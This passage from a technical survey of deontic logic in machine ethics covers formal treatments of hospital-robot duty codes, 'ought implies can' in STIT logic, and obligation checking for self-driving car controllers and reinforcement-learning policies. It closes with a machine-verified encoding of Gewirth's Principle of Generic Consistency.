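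We could instead hold R1's choice fixed when comparing R2's actions. Giving the drug on time is then better whichever row R1 chooses, so O₂m is true. R1's duty stays the same, and the two duties match code O*. Whether R2 has a duty therefore depends on how we compare its actions. Bringsjord and colleagues avoid the problem by writing the duties directly into the codes, which also lets them consider codes such as J that conflict with the ranking.

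The approach comes from the philosopher John Horty, who adapted the idea of comparing actions from decision theory in *Agency and obligation* (1996). In *Agency and deontic logic* (2001), he argued that what an agent ought to do can differ from what it ought to be that the agent does. Suppose one person secretly places a coin heads or tails up while another decides whether to bet on it. A correct bet wins €10, a wrong bet wins nothing, and not betting earns €5. In the best histories the second person bets and wins, so judged by those alone, it ought to be that this person bets. But neither bet is better than refusing, because each might win nothing, so the person has no duty to bet.

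### Assuming that robots do their duty

The best actions are the same on every history through a moment, so the deontic arrows from all these histories lead to the same places. An agent with finitely many actions always has at least one best action. The arrows are therefore serial, transitive and Euclidean, and each robot's O obeys KD45, as it does when we define obligation from an S5 necessity.

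In the second step of the hospital proof, Bringsjord and colleagues assume that robots meet all "stringent" obligations, which are obligations to see to it that one has an obligation. For R1, the assumption is O₁O₁p → [1]p. They consider these obligations more demanding than ordinary ones. But KD45 contains axiom 4, O₁p → O₁O₁p, so in KD45 every obligation is stringent. The assumption then implies O₁p → [1]p, and therefore O₁p → p. This is axiom T for duty, the axiom that made S5 unsuitable for the supervisor program.

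They support the assumption by comparing it with ◊□p → □p, a theorem of S5. However, the assumption is not a theorem of the STIT logic. On the histories in the bottom row, O₁k and O₁O₁k are true but R1 ends life support. Adding the assumption as an axiom would have a strange result:

1. O₁k → k, from the assumption.
2. □(O₁k → k), by necessitation.
3. O₁k → □O₁k, because R1's duties are the same on every history through the moment.
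4. O₁k → □k, from steps 2 and 3 by distribution.

If R1 ought to keep life support on, it would then be settled that life support stays on, and R1 would have no choice about it. A designer can avoid this by using the assumption only as a premise about the history that actually occurs. The proof then shows what happens if the robots obey code O*, but someone still has to make sure that they do.

Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not handle breaches of duty. They expect people who work with robots to neglect some of their duties, and they cite Chisholm's puzzle to show why such neglect is hard to reason about.

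### The same hospital in standard deontic logic

In *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (2015), Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg formalised the hospital in SDL. They kept the two robots, four codes and ranking from the 2006 version. Their main change was to make the outcomes depend on which actions occur, without an operator for "sees to it that". They chose SDL because an earlier paper had asserted that the STIT logic was not essentially different from it.

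The theorem prover Hyper took 2.6 seconds to show that code O* is incompatible with the claim that something other than the best outcome is permitted. Pellet, another reasoner, took about the same time. Code O* was the only code to pass this test.

This result is weaker than the 2006 result because it shows only that the best outcome occurs in every acceptable world. R1 might still end life support in the actual world. But the proof doesn't need to assume that the robots fulfil their duties, so a program using this version can represent a robot breaching its duty.

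The proof also works in K, but axiom D matters when people combine codes. J* and O give R2 opposite duties, so they can't both be in force in SDL. J and O are compatible because J concerns only R1 and O concerns only R2.

In the SDL version, the robots' names appear only inside descriptions of actions, such as "ag1 terminates life support", which identify who acts but not who has the duty. The table shows the difference.

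| Claim | In SDL | In STIT |
|---|---|---|
| R1 ought to keep H1 on life support | It ought to be that R1 does not end it | O₁k |
| R2 ought to make sure that R1 keeps H1 on life support | The same formula | O₂k |
| R1 is able to keep H1 on life support | No formula | ◊[1]k |
| The robots can achieve the best outcome only together | No formula | ◊b ∧ ¬◊[1]b ∧ ¬◊[2]b |

Under code O*, SDL implies that the best outcome ought to occur. In STIT, if we compute the duties from the ranking, neither robot has a duty to bring about that outcome, because neither can do so alone. If H1 dies, an investigator needs to know whether R2 had a duty to stop R1, but can't tell from the SDL formula.

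SDL had the practical advantage that programs could already decide its formulas. Athena could check a STIT proof that someone had written, but Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, note that the 2005 work did not provide a proof search that was certain to end, and could not explain why a search had failed. They designed an algorithm that always stops and produces either a proof or a countermodel. In the hospital, it could answer three kinds of question:

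- Does R1 have a duty to keep life support on, given the code and the facts?
- Would R2 comply with the code if it delayed the drug?
- Can R2 still fulfil all its duties together?

These answers can take a lot of computation. Lyon and van Berkel report that deciding STIT formulas without obligations is NP-complete for one agent but NEXPTIME-complete for several. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the number of steps needed to check a solution can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

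### Ten readings of "ought implies can"

Kanger's definition gave us one version of "ought implies can", Op → ◊p. In STIT, we can also ask whether the agent who has the duty is able to fulfil it. *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2021) collects ten readings of the principle from the philosophical literature and works out what each one assumes.

In their basic logic, □ and [i] obey S5 and duties are the same throughout a moment. Oᵢp has the weaker reading "it ought to be the case for agent i that p", and the ideal worlds may lie outside the present moment. They then consider four further conditions, each of which corresponds to an axiom:

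- There is at least one ideal world: Oᵢp → ¬Oᵢ¬p, which is axiom D.
- All ideal worlds lie within the present moment: □p → Oᵢp.
- If a world is ideal, so is every other world in the same choice: Oᵢp → Oᵢ[i]p.
- At least one choice consists entirely of ideal worlds: Oᵢp → ¬Oᵢ¬[i]p.

In the next table, the third column shows which duties each reading covers, and the last column lists axioms that are enough to prove that reading in their system.

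| What "can" means | Formula | Duties covered | Axioms added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logically possible | Oᵢp → ¬Oᵢ¬p | All | D |
| Actually possible | Oᵢp → ◊p | All | D and □p → Oᵢp |
| Able to ensure it | Oᵢp → ◊[i]p | All | □p → Oᵢp and Oᵢp → ¬Oᵢ¬[i]p |
| Possible to violate | Oᵢp → ◊¬p | Those with ◊¬p | None |
| Able to refrain | Oᵢp → ◊[i]¬[i]p | Those with ◊¬p | None |
| Could go either way | Oᵢp → (◊p ∧ ◊¬p) | Those with ◊¬p | D and □p → Oᵢp |
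| Able to ensure it, and it could fail | Oᵢp → (◊[i]p ∧ ◊¬p) | Those with ◊¬p | □p → Oᵢp and Oᵢp → ¬Oᵢ¬[i]p |
| In control | Oᵢp → (◊[i]p ∧ ◊[i]¬p) | Those with ◊[i]¬p | □p → Oᵢp and Oᵢp → ¬Oᵢ¬[i]p |
| Ought to be possible | Oᵢp → Oᵢ◊p | All | None |
| Ought to be able to ensure it | Oᵢp → Oᵢ◊[i]p | All | Oᵢp → Oᵢ[i]p |

The necessitation rule makes every logical truth obligatory. Nobody can violate such a duty, so Oᵢp → ◊¬p would be false for it. Van Berkel and Lyon therefore limit five of the readings to duties that are defined as possible to violate. The fourth reading then holds by definition, and they admit that the solution may seem ad hoc. *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning* (van Berkel, 2023) instead studies the ten readings in a non-normal logic.

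Suppose R2 ought to make sure that H2 gets the drug on time, written O₂m. The table shows four situations R2 might be in.

| Situation | Possible: ◊m | R2 can ensure it: ◊[2]m | R2 can prevent it: ◊[2]¬m |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug cupboard is empty | No | No | Yes |
| R2 can deliver the drug only if R1 unlocks the cupboard | Yes | No | Yes |
| Either robot can deliver the drug alone | Yes | Yes | No |
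| Only R2 can deliver the drug, and needs no help | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If "can" means "actually possible", R2 has no duty when the cupboard is empty, but it still has one when it needs R1's help. This reading requires ideal worlds to exist and to lie within the present moment.

If "can" means "able to ensure it", R2 also has no duty when it needs R1's help. This reading is a theorem of Horty's logic. The proof from the axioms in the table starts with a choice that consists entirely of ideal worlds. If Oᵢp is true, p is true throughout that choice. Since the choice is available at the present moment, the agent is able to see to it that p. This reading also implies that duties are logically and actually possible. Designers who accept it should then write R2's duty as one it can perform alone, such as asking R1 to unlock the cupboard.

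On the control reading, R2 must also be able to prevent the delivery. Van Berkel and Lyon suggest that this requirement may be too strong, and the third situation supports them. If either robot can deliver the drug, neither can prevent the other from delivering it. Neither robot then has a duty to deliver it on the control reading, so H2 could be left in pain without anyone breaking a rule.

On the last of the ten readings, R2 still has its duty when the cupboard is empty, and it ought to have been able to deliver the drug. The ideal worlds then belong to other moments, where someone has stocked the cupboard. This suits an auditor who wants to record that the hospital failed H2, but a planner also needs to know what R2 can do now. The reading is independent of the three on which a duty must be logically possible, actually possible or within the agent's ability.

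An agent may also be able to do something without knowing how. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen discuss one of Horty's puzzles, in which a coin already lies hidden on a table and an agent wins €10 only by betting on the correct side. The agent knows that it ought to win, and one of its bets would ensure this, but it can't tell which. The ability reading therefore still permits duties that the agent can't knowingly fulfil. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen add a separate "subjective" obligation, which takes into account every situation that the agent can't distinguish from the real one.

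### From beliefs to goals

A hospital robot has to act on what it believes about its patients, and those beliefs change. Some of the same researchers later used the deontic cognitive event calculus, a logic with operators for beliefs, obligations, intentions and other attitudes. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, explain why ethics needs so many operators. They use the doctrine of double effect, which says when an action with both good and bad effects is permissible. In their version, the agent must meet these conditions:

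- It believes that the action is not forbidden.
- It believes that the good effects sufficiently outweigh the bad ones.
- It intends the good effects and none of the bad ones.
- It doesn't use the bad effects as a means to the good ones, unless it knows that they harm only itself.
- It would prefer a situation in which it did not have to perform the action.

R1 would fail this test if it ended H1's life support, because H1's death would be its means of obtaining the organs. The number of people saved makes no difference. A program given only the ranking of outcomes could not apply the test, because it would have no record of what the robot intended. The logic must also record when the agent held each belief and intention, because the test depends on what the agent believed and intended when it acted.

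In this calculus, the obligation O(a, t, p, q) means that at time t, agent a ought to bring about q if p holds. The condition is part of the operator, as in dyadic deontic logic. The main rule for obligations is that if an agent believes p, and believes that it ought to bring about q if p holds, then it has q as a goal. For example, if R2 believes that H2 is in pain, and that it ought to give the drug to a patient in pain, it gets the goal of giving H2 the drug. The rule doesn't imply that R2 achieves the goal, so it avoids the problem with the 2006 assumption.

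The calculus can also express general claims about robots and patients. Bringsjord and colleagues had pointed out that even Isaac Asimov's rule against robots harming humans requires such generality, since it covers every robot, every human and every kind of harm.

Finding proofs is harder in modal logic than in propositional logic. Govindarajulu and colleagues warn that treating operators such as "believes" as ordinary predicates is fast but can quickly cause contradictions. Their program instead replaces each modal formula with a new letter and passes the result to an ordinary prover. If the prover finds no proof, the program applies the modal rules and tries again. The researchers had not yet proved that its algorithm finds only correct proofs or that it finds every proof.

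In the simplified calculus they implement, beliefs carry forward in time. Once R2 believes that H2 needs the drug, no rule removes the resulting goal after R2 delivers the drug.

### Actions that create and end duties

Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, address this by letting actions change the deontic accessibility relation. A situation is a sequence of actions, and O(s′, s) means that s′ is acceptable from the standpoint of s. In their example, an agent goes through a door:

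| Action | Effect on the agent's duties |
|---|---|
| Walk to the door | None |
| Unlock the door | Creates a duty to get it locked |
| Lock the door | Ends that duty and creates a duty to notify the manager |
| Notify the manager | Ends the duty to notify |

A duty stays in force until some action ends it, so the designer doesn't have to list every action that leaves it unchanged. For example, a new prescription could create R2's duty to deliver a drug, and delivering the drug could end that duty.

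The designer chooses conditions on the accessibility relation in the initial situation, and Kalala and colleagues argue that these conditions still hold after every action the agent can perform. They say that the result is von Wright's standard deontic logic (SDL) if every situation has at least one situation acceptable from it and every acceptable situation is acceptable from itself. But the second condition adds O(Op → p), the principle that duties ought to be fulfilled, which SDL lacks, so the logic they describe is the stronger system OM+.

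Their rule for ending a duty also needs correcting. It keeps only the acceptable situations in which the required thing is false, which makes the opposite obligatory by the definition of obligation. After notifying the manager, the agent ought not to have done so. A duty ends if the required thing is false in at least one acceptable situation. The relation O(s′, s) also doesn't specify an agent, so using it for R1 and R2 would require a separate relation for each robot.

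## Self-driving cars checked against their obligations

The designers of the hospital robots wrote a code of duties and then worked out what would happen if the robots obeyed it. Engineers who build a car's controller often start instead by assigning values to outcomes, then design the controller to choose actions that lead to high values. It is hard to tell from these values alone whether the car has, for example, a duty to give way. *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) uses a deontic logic to find out whether the car has such duties.

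Designers give the program a model of the car's controller and a duty they want the car to have, and it outputs "yes" or "no". "Yes" means that the car has the duty, although it might still breach it. If the output is "no", the designers can change the values and run the program again. Unlike the supervisor that guided Pac-Man, the program doesn't guide the car.

Engineers usually verify controllers with temporal logic, where □p means that p is true now and at every later moment. Since this includes the present, □p implies p (axiom T), so □ can't mean "ought". Shea-Blymyer and Abbas chose Horty's dominance act utilitarianism, a logic that can distinguish four claims: the car will change lanes, it can change lanes, it sees to it that it changes lanes, and it ought to change lanes.

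### From values to duties

As in the hospital example, an action is the set of histories it leaves open, but each history now has a numerical value. One action dominates another if it leads to better results whatever the other agents do. Op, read as "the car ought to see to it that p", is true if every undominated action guarantees p.

Suppose a car is joining a highway and another car is already in the lane. The designers have chosen these values:

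| Joining car | Other car slows down | Other car keeps its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Yields | 9 | 8 |
| Doesn't yield | 7 | 0 (collision) |

The worst result of yielding, 8, is better than the best result of not yielding, 7. Yielding is therefore the only undominated action, and it guarantees that there is no collision. So the car ought to see to it that there is no collision.

Suppose the designers want the car to join faster and raise the 7 to 10. Not yielding is now better if the other car slows down and worse if it doesn't, so neither action dominates the other. Because both actions are undominated and one of them leaves a collision possible, the car no longer has a duty to avoid a collision, even though the designers haven't changed the value of a collision.

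A real controller keeps running, so its histories have no end. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore represent it as a finite diagram of states, with arrows labelled by actions and weights. A further rule combines the weights along a run into one value. For example, if each weight is a time to collision, the value of a run can be the shortest time along it. The program then works as follows:

1. For each action available at the start, it computes the highest and lowest values of the runs that begin with that action.
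2. It discards any action whose highest value is below the lowest value of another action.
3. For each remaining action, it uses a standard model checker, nuXmv, to test whether every run that begins with that action satisfies p.
4. It answers "yes" if they all do.

The paper gives a bound on the computation time but no running times in seconds. The third step takes time proportional to the size of the diagram, but the bound doubles with each unit added to the length of the formula. For duties with a condition, the time also grows exponentially with the number of steps the condition covers.

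The second step can miss duties in a model with several agents. If yielding were worth 9 and 6 instead of 9 and 8, it would still beat not yielding, worth 7 and 0, in each column, so it would be the only undominated action by the logic's definition. But the ranges 6 to 9 and 0 to 7 overlap, so the program would keep both actions and find no duty. The hospital robot R2 likewise had a duty under one way of comparing actions and none under the other.

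### What the formulas revealed about the driving rules

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of six rules from Intel's Mobileye division, meant to prevent all accidents if every car follows them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found two of the rules too vague to formalise: being careful where visibility is limited, and avoiding an accident if the car can do so without causing another. The table gives simplified versions of their formulas for the other four. G means "now and always", and [d]p means that the car deliberately sees to it that p, which is to say that its action guarantees p and p was not already settled.

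| Rule | Formula | Meaning of the letters |
|---|---|---|
| Do not hit someone from behind | O¬h | h: the car hits the one ahead |
| Do not cut in recklessly | OG¬r | r: the car cuts in recklessly |
| Right of way is given, not taken | OG(¬g → ¬m) | g: the car has been given right of way; m: it drives through |
| You need not wait forever for a perfect gap | P¬[d]q, if the car wants to change lanes | q: the car waits until it has right of way |

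The first rule has two reasonable versions. O¬h requires that the car does not hit anyone, and this duty disappears when a crash becomes unavoidable. O¬[d]h requires only that the car does not deliberately hit anyone. This duty remains when a crash is unavoidable, but the car fulfils it trivially.

For the third rule, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first tried a formula equivalent to O(¬m ∨ g), where g means that every other car gives way. If the car skids on a wet road and can't avoid driving through, ¬m is false on every history. The duty then becomes Og, so the car ought to make everyone else give way. They rejected this as unreasonable and adopted the formula in the table. However, ¬g → ¬m is equivalent to ¬m ∨ g, so the new formula has the same consequence. They also added a duty for all the cars as a group to give someone right of way, since otherwise traffic could stop.

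In *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020), Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote the fourth rule as a duty not to wait deliberately for right of way, which would sometimes require a car to force its way in. In 2021 they changed the rule to a permission.

They also object to a principle behind RSS, that a car is responsible only for accidents involving itself. Let a be an accident between two other cars that this car could bring about, for example by braking repeatedly. To refrain from causing it is [d]¬[d]a. On their reading, RSS allows a car to refrain from refraining, but in this logic that is the same as causing the accident:

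1. A car refrains when it could have chosen an action that deliberately brings about a, but chose another.
2. If it deliberately does not refrain, refraining was possible, so an action that brings about a was available.
3. Since the car did not refrain, it chose such an action, which is [d]a.

RSS would therefore allow cars to cause accidents between other cars. But [d]a is true only if the car's action guarantees the accident, whatever the other drivers do. Repeated braking usually makes an accident more likely without guaranteeing it, so the formula doesn't cover many of the cases that make the principle look wrong.

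### A highway controller

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested Alain Girault's 2004 controller for joining and leaving a highway. No collisions occur if every car uses it. In almost any state of their model, however, a car without the controller can hit one that uses it. The car with the controller can't prevent this alone, so it has no duty to avoid collisions in those states.

The program rejected the duty to see to it that there is never a collision, even when that duty was conditional on there never being one. In Åqvist's system E, O(p|p) is always true. But in Horty's logic, the condition affects only how the actions are compared, and the best actions must still guarantee p on all their histories. Avoiding collisions is a task for both cars, so it requires a duty of the group.

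Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explain permission, Pp, as meaning that the car can ensure p without breaching a duty, but they define it as ¬O¬p, the weaker condition that the car has no duty to ensure ¬p. A car with no duty to avoid a collision at the next step therefore has permission to collide.

In their second model, another car usually avoids collisions and the first car can choose whether to yield. The table shows the results when the car is entering the highway.

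| | Original model | Second model, favouring yielding | Second model, favouring not yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty not to collide at the next step | No | Yes | No |
| Permission not to wait for right of way | Yes, but trivially | No | Yes |
| Permission to force its way in deliberately | No | No | Yes |

Changing the weights gave the car the assertiveness that RSS allows, but it also permitted aggressive driving and removed the duty not to collide. Weights that favoured cautious driving could instead remove an ambulance's permission to leave the highway early.

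### After a breach

Values can also determine what a car should do after it breaches a duty. In an example from the 2020 paper, a car is behind a slower one and ought to stay in its lane, because overtaking risks a head-on collision. If it overtakes anyway, only the histories that follow from that choice remain. In the best of these, the car returns to its lane within two steps, so it now has a duty to do that, and nobody has to write a separate contrary-to-duty rule.

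Duties don't always carry over from one moment to the next. If the car ought to make p true at the next step but takes a dominated action, the duty may be gone when that step arrives. The 2021 paper proves that the duty persists if the car takes an undominated action. But that action guarantees p, so by then p is settled and therefore trivially obligatory.

In *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, Shea-Blymyer (2021) points out that the logic can't represent an impossible duty or a true moral dilemma. When two incompatible actions are both undominated, the car only has to ensure what both actions guarantee. The survey mistakenly describes SDL and Horty's "ought" as S5, although neither obeys axiom T.

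### Expected utility and learned policies

Dominance doesn't depend on how likely each outcome is. In *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2022) replaced it with expected utility for agents trained by reinforcement learning. An action's quality is the average quality of the best actions available in the states it might lead to, weighted by the probability of reaching each state. An agent ought to bring about whatever all its highest-quality actions guarantee. An obligation can also concern a probability, such as keeping the chance of speeding below some limit.

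In the highway example with the raised value of 10, the result depends on how likely the other car is to slow down:

| Probability that the other car slows down | Yielding | Not yielding | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8.8 | 8 | To yield |
| 0.9 | 8.9 | 9 | Not to yield |

In the second row, the car ought not to yield despite a one in ten chance of a collision. If the designers valued a collision at −100 instead of 0, not yielding would be worth −1, and the car would again have a duty to yield.

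The resulting "ought" is still a normal operator and obeys axiom D, so an agent's duties can't conflict. The paper also proves that two agents can't have directly opposite duties.

When an agent's policy (its rule for choosing an action in each state) lacks a desired obligation, the designers need a way to change the policy. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) adapts policy improvement, a standard method that repeatedly changes a policy to increase its expected reward. The adapted method searches for the policy with the highest expected reward that satisfies a deontic formula. The paper proves that this method reaches a local maximum, which may not be the best policy overall. In the second row of the table, a constraint that rules out collisions would make the car yield and reduce the expected value by 0.1.

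### Duties under incomplete information

An agent may also be uncertain about the facts of its situation. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, May 2026) proposes deontic action model logic, which combines duties with an S5 operator for knowledge. Each world has a number for how desirable it is. An agent ought to perform an action under a condition if the condition is true after the action and no other available action has a higher expected value. The logic computes this value by taking the worlds the agent can't rule out and averaging their desirability, treating them as equally likely.

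In a well-known puzzle, ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, and a rescuer doesn't know which. Blocking the miners' shaft against a flood saves all ten, blocking the other saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. The expected number saved is five for blocking either shaft and nine for blocking neither, so the rescuer ought to block neither. Under the dominance rule, no action dominates another, so the rescuer would have no duty to choose any of them.

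In Cignarale's second example, Alice must choose between two drugs for a patient. The first nearly always works, but never in patients with a certain allergy. The second works 40% of the time. The patient has the allergy, which Bethany knows but Alice doesn't. For Alice, the first drug has an expected value of 50 and the second 40, so she ought to give the first, even though it will fail. This model uses KD45 instead of S5 because Alice falsely believes that Bethany doesn't know about the allergy either.

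Cignarale derives a duty for Bethany to tell Alice about the allergy, but it doesn't follow from the expected values. Bethany can't rule out either drug, so telling Alice and staying silent both have a value of 20, the average of 0 and 40. Since ties count as highest, Bethany has an unconditional duty to do each. The duty to tell Alice stands out only because Cignarale adds the condition that Alice must know about the allergy, which Bethany can't meet by staying silent. To derive the duty from the values, the logic would have to account for which drug Alice will choose after each of Bethany's actions.

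### Where the duties come from

If a car's duties are derived from its values, designers who reward it for forcing its way in may give it a duty to do so. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that an agent that always acts optimally always meets its obligations. An auditor who relied on these duties would therefore never find a breach by a car that perfectly maximised its values, however badly it drove. The supervisor program that used S5 had a similar problem.

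The method also produces duties unrelated to ethics. If all the best histories happen to keep the motor's energy use within some limit, the car has a duty to keep it there, even if nobody considered energy when choosing the values. The 2022 paper acknowledges that a system may have thousands of duties, including one to start in its starting state. The paper's program uses human feedback to learn which duties a designer finds interesting.

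Shea-Blymyer and Abbas argue that a utility function already contains ethical and social values, and that people need to make those values explicit. They add that their logic is not committed to any ethical theory and is called "utilitarian" only because it uses utilities. This is a good defence if "the car ought to yield" means only that the car's values commit it to yielding. Designers can then compare these commitments with RSS or the law. But the values can't also be the standard for judging the car, because a mistake in them would change the standard too.

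Other researchers write the duties first and then check the system against them. Deontic temporal logic suits this because it combines O with operators for time. The order of the operators matters. For example, if p means that a program keeps a patient's data private, OGp is a present duty to keep the data private from now on. GOp means that the duty holds at every moment, so it still applies after a breach.

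*Formal Raising* (2026) describes how Priya and Rao used such a logic and automated theorem proving to check the fairness and explainability of a loan-prediction system and of COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) takes its rules from sources including an ethics review, a data-protection assessment and the EU AI Act, and compiles those rules into constraints for verification.

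Scheutz and Little instead use expert demonstrations to teach a reinforcement-learning agent which actions are obligatory or permitted in certain states. These duties don't come from the agent's reward, but the agent could mistake an expert's habit for a duty.

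## Gewirth's principle of ethics proved by machine

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose is logically committed to the Principle of Generic Consistency. Under this principle, every agent must accept that all agents have rights to freedom and well-being. In his view, the principle doesn't have to come from designers' values, as the cars' duties did, or from a written code, as the hospital robots' duties did.

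Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, encoded Gewirth's argument in the proof assistant Isabelle and proved its conclusion. They were interested partly because András Kornai had proposed in 2014 using the principle as a safeguard for artificial general intelligence. A machine that recognised itself and humans as agents would have to respect human rights or contradict itself.

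### The argument

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller follow a summary by Deryck Beyleveld, who defended the argument in a 1991 book. Its main steps are:

1. I act for some purpose.
2. So I regard this purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them, which means that others ought not to interfere with them.
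6. So every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

Gewirth considered the last step purely logical, since the earlier steps apply to anyone who can say "I".

Step 5 is harder to accept. Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2021) sets out Gewirth's defence of it. If others have no duty to leave my freedom and well-being alone, they may take these away, so it is permissible that I lack them. But I have already accepted that I must have them. A critic can reply that "must" and "may" express different standards here. A chess player must protect the king, but the opponent may still attack it. Beyleveld (2012), in *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights*, acknowledges widespread scepticism about Gewirth's claim.

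### Why one modality is not enough

SDL has an operator for obligation, but the argument also needs the following:

| What the argument must express | Example | Logic chosen | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional duties | If my freedom is a necessary good, I ought to have it | Carmo and Jones's dyadic logic | It is meant to handle breaches of duty and inconsistent information |
| Possibility | My freedom is possible but not guaranteed | The necessity operators of the same logic | They separate what is still open from what was possible in principle |
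| The speaker | I act for a purpose | David Kaplan's logic of demonstratives | Gewirth argues from the agent's own viewpoint |
| Generality | I need freedom for every purpose | Higher-order quantifiers | The premises cover all purposes and properties |

In Kaplan's logic, a sentence expresses a proposition only relative to a viewpoint. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's viewpoints consist of a speaker and a world, leaving out Kaplan's place and time. A sentence is "indexically valid" if it is true from every viewpoint, at that viewpoint's own world. In Kaplan's full logic, "I am here now" is indexically valid because it is true whenever anyone says it. But it isn't necessary, because the speaker could have been somewhere else. The necessitation rule therefore fails for indexical validity, and Nitpick found a countermodel to the rule.

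Gewirth held that agents must accept each step of the argument simply because of what it means to be an agent. To represent this, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added an operator for "it is a priori that", which applies to any sentence that is indexically valid. The resulting sentence is true at every world or at none.

Combining these logics takes little extra machinery. A sentence is now a function of a viewpoint and a world, rather than of a world alone as in the embedding used for Gödel's argument. The definitions of the modal operators pass the viewpoint along unchanged.

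### Carmo and Jones's logic

José Carmo and Andrew Jones's logic has a function, ob, that takes a set of worlds, called a context, and returns the propositions that are obligatory in it. Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent (2018), in *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL*, give five conditions on this function:

1. A contradiction is never obligatory.
2. If two propositions are true at the same worlds of a context, either both are obligatory there or neither is.
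3. Obligatory propositions can be joined with "and" if they can all be true together in the context.
4. If q is obligatory in a context, then "if we are in that context, q" is obligatory in any wider context.
5. If q is obligatory in a context, it stays obligatory in any narrower context where it can still be true.

Each world w also has two sets of alternatives. The set av(w) contains the worlds that are actually still open, and is never empty. The set pv(w) contains the worlds that are potentially available, including w itself and everything in av(w). The operators are then:

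| Formula | True at w when | Axiom or meaning |
|---|---|---|
| □ₐq | q is true throughout av(w) | D, because av(w) is never empty |
| □ₚq | q is true throughout pv(w) | T, because pv(w) contains w |
| O(q\|p) | q is obligatory in the context of all p-worlds | Conditional duty |
| Oₐq | q is obligatory in av(w) and false somewhere in it | Actual duty |
| Oᵢq | q is obligatory in pv(w) and false somewhere in it | Ideal duty |

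The subscript in Oᵢ now stands for "ideal" rather than for an agent. It must be possible to breach both kinds of unconditional duty, so, unlike in SDL, logical truths are not obligatory.

In the data-protection example, the company can no longer undo its unlawful processing of the data, so c is false at every world in av(w). But c is true at some worlds in pv(w). The company can therefore have breached an ideal duty, Oᵢc, and have an actual duty to erase the data, Oₐe. Åqvist's system E needed a full ranking for the audit and a smaller one for the advice, but this logic can express both duties in one model.

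Unfortunately, the five conditions also create duties that nobody wanted. Kjos-Hanssen (2020), in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones*, derives them from conditions 2, 4 and 5. Let s be "the company sells the data", and suppose that every combination of c and s is possible:

1. c is obligatory in the context of all worlds.
2. c is obligatory given c ∨ ¬s, by condition 5.
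3. (c ∨ ¬s) → c is obligatory in the context of all worlds, by condition 4. This is equivalent to c ∨ s.
4. c ∨ s is obligatory given ¬c, by condition 5.
5. s is obligatory given ¬c, by condition 2, because c ∨ s and s are true at the same ¬c-worlds.

So if the company processes data unlawfully, it ought to sell the data. The same derivation shows that it ought to erase the data and that it ought not to. These duties don't produce a contradiction, because condition 3 joins only compatible propositions, but they make the logic useless for deciding what to do after a breach.

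Kjos-Hanssen traces the problem to two ideas of what is obligatory. If anything true in every ideal world of a context is obligatory, condition 4 is reasonable but condition 5 is too strong. If only the proposition that exactly picks out the ideal worlds is obligatory, the reverse is true.

Carmo and Jones revised their conditions in 2022, but a milder problem remains. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* gives the example of a student who ought to get an A if the grade is an A or a B, and a C if it is a C or a D. The revised conditions then imply that the student ought to get a C if the grade is a B, C or D, although a B is better. The logic in the Gewirth encoding uses the older conditions, so it has the more serious problem.

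### From a necessary good to a right

The most important modal inference comes between steps 4 and 5. Let f be "I have freedom and well-being", and let g be "it is a priori that f is good for me". The available premises are O(f|g), □ₚg, ◊ₚf and ◊ₚ¬f.

1. f is obligatory in the context of all g-worlds, by O(f|g).
2. Every world in pv(w) is a g-world, by □ₚg, so pv(w) is a narrower context or the same one.
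3. f is true somewhere in pv(w), by ◊ₚf, so f is obligatory in pv(w) by condition 5.
4. f is false somewhere in pv(w), by ◊ₚ¬f, so the duty can be breached.
5. Therefore Oᵢf: ideally, I ought to have freedom and well-being.

This is a restricted form of factual detachment. As in system E, the condition must be settled before the program can drop it. The rest of the proof leads to a right:

1. Oᵢ◊ₐf, by the added principle that whatever ought to be so ought to be actually possible.
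2. Ideally, nobody ought to interfere with my freedom and well-being, because Fuenmayor and Benzmüller treat "someone interferes with f" as equivalent to ¬◊ₐf.
3. I have a right to freedom and well-being, by their definition of a right.

### What the provers found

In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2026) prove a weak and a strong version of Gewirth's principle. In the weak version, each agent can truly say "I have a right to my freedom and well-being". In the strong version, it is true from every viewpoint that every agent has this right. They also derive that if X and Y each regard themselves as agents, Y must accept a duty not to interfere with X. Isabelle can verify the whole proof in under a second on an ordinary laptop, and automatic provers can find the proof of each step.

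To make the argument valid, they had to add or amend several premises:

- Being an agent is essential, so anyone who is an agent from one viewpoint is an agent from all of them.
- If q is possible, then q is obligatory given that it is a priori good for someone.
- What ought to be so ought to be actually possible. The familiar "ought implies can", Oᵢq → ◊ₚq, is already a theorem, but it was not enough.
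- Someone interferes with q if and only if q is not actually possible.

The interference premise has to hold at every world, not only at the world of each viewpoint. When Fuenmayor and Benzmüller tried the weaker version, the tools neither proved nor refuted the theorem.

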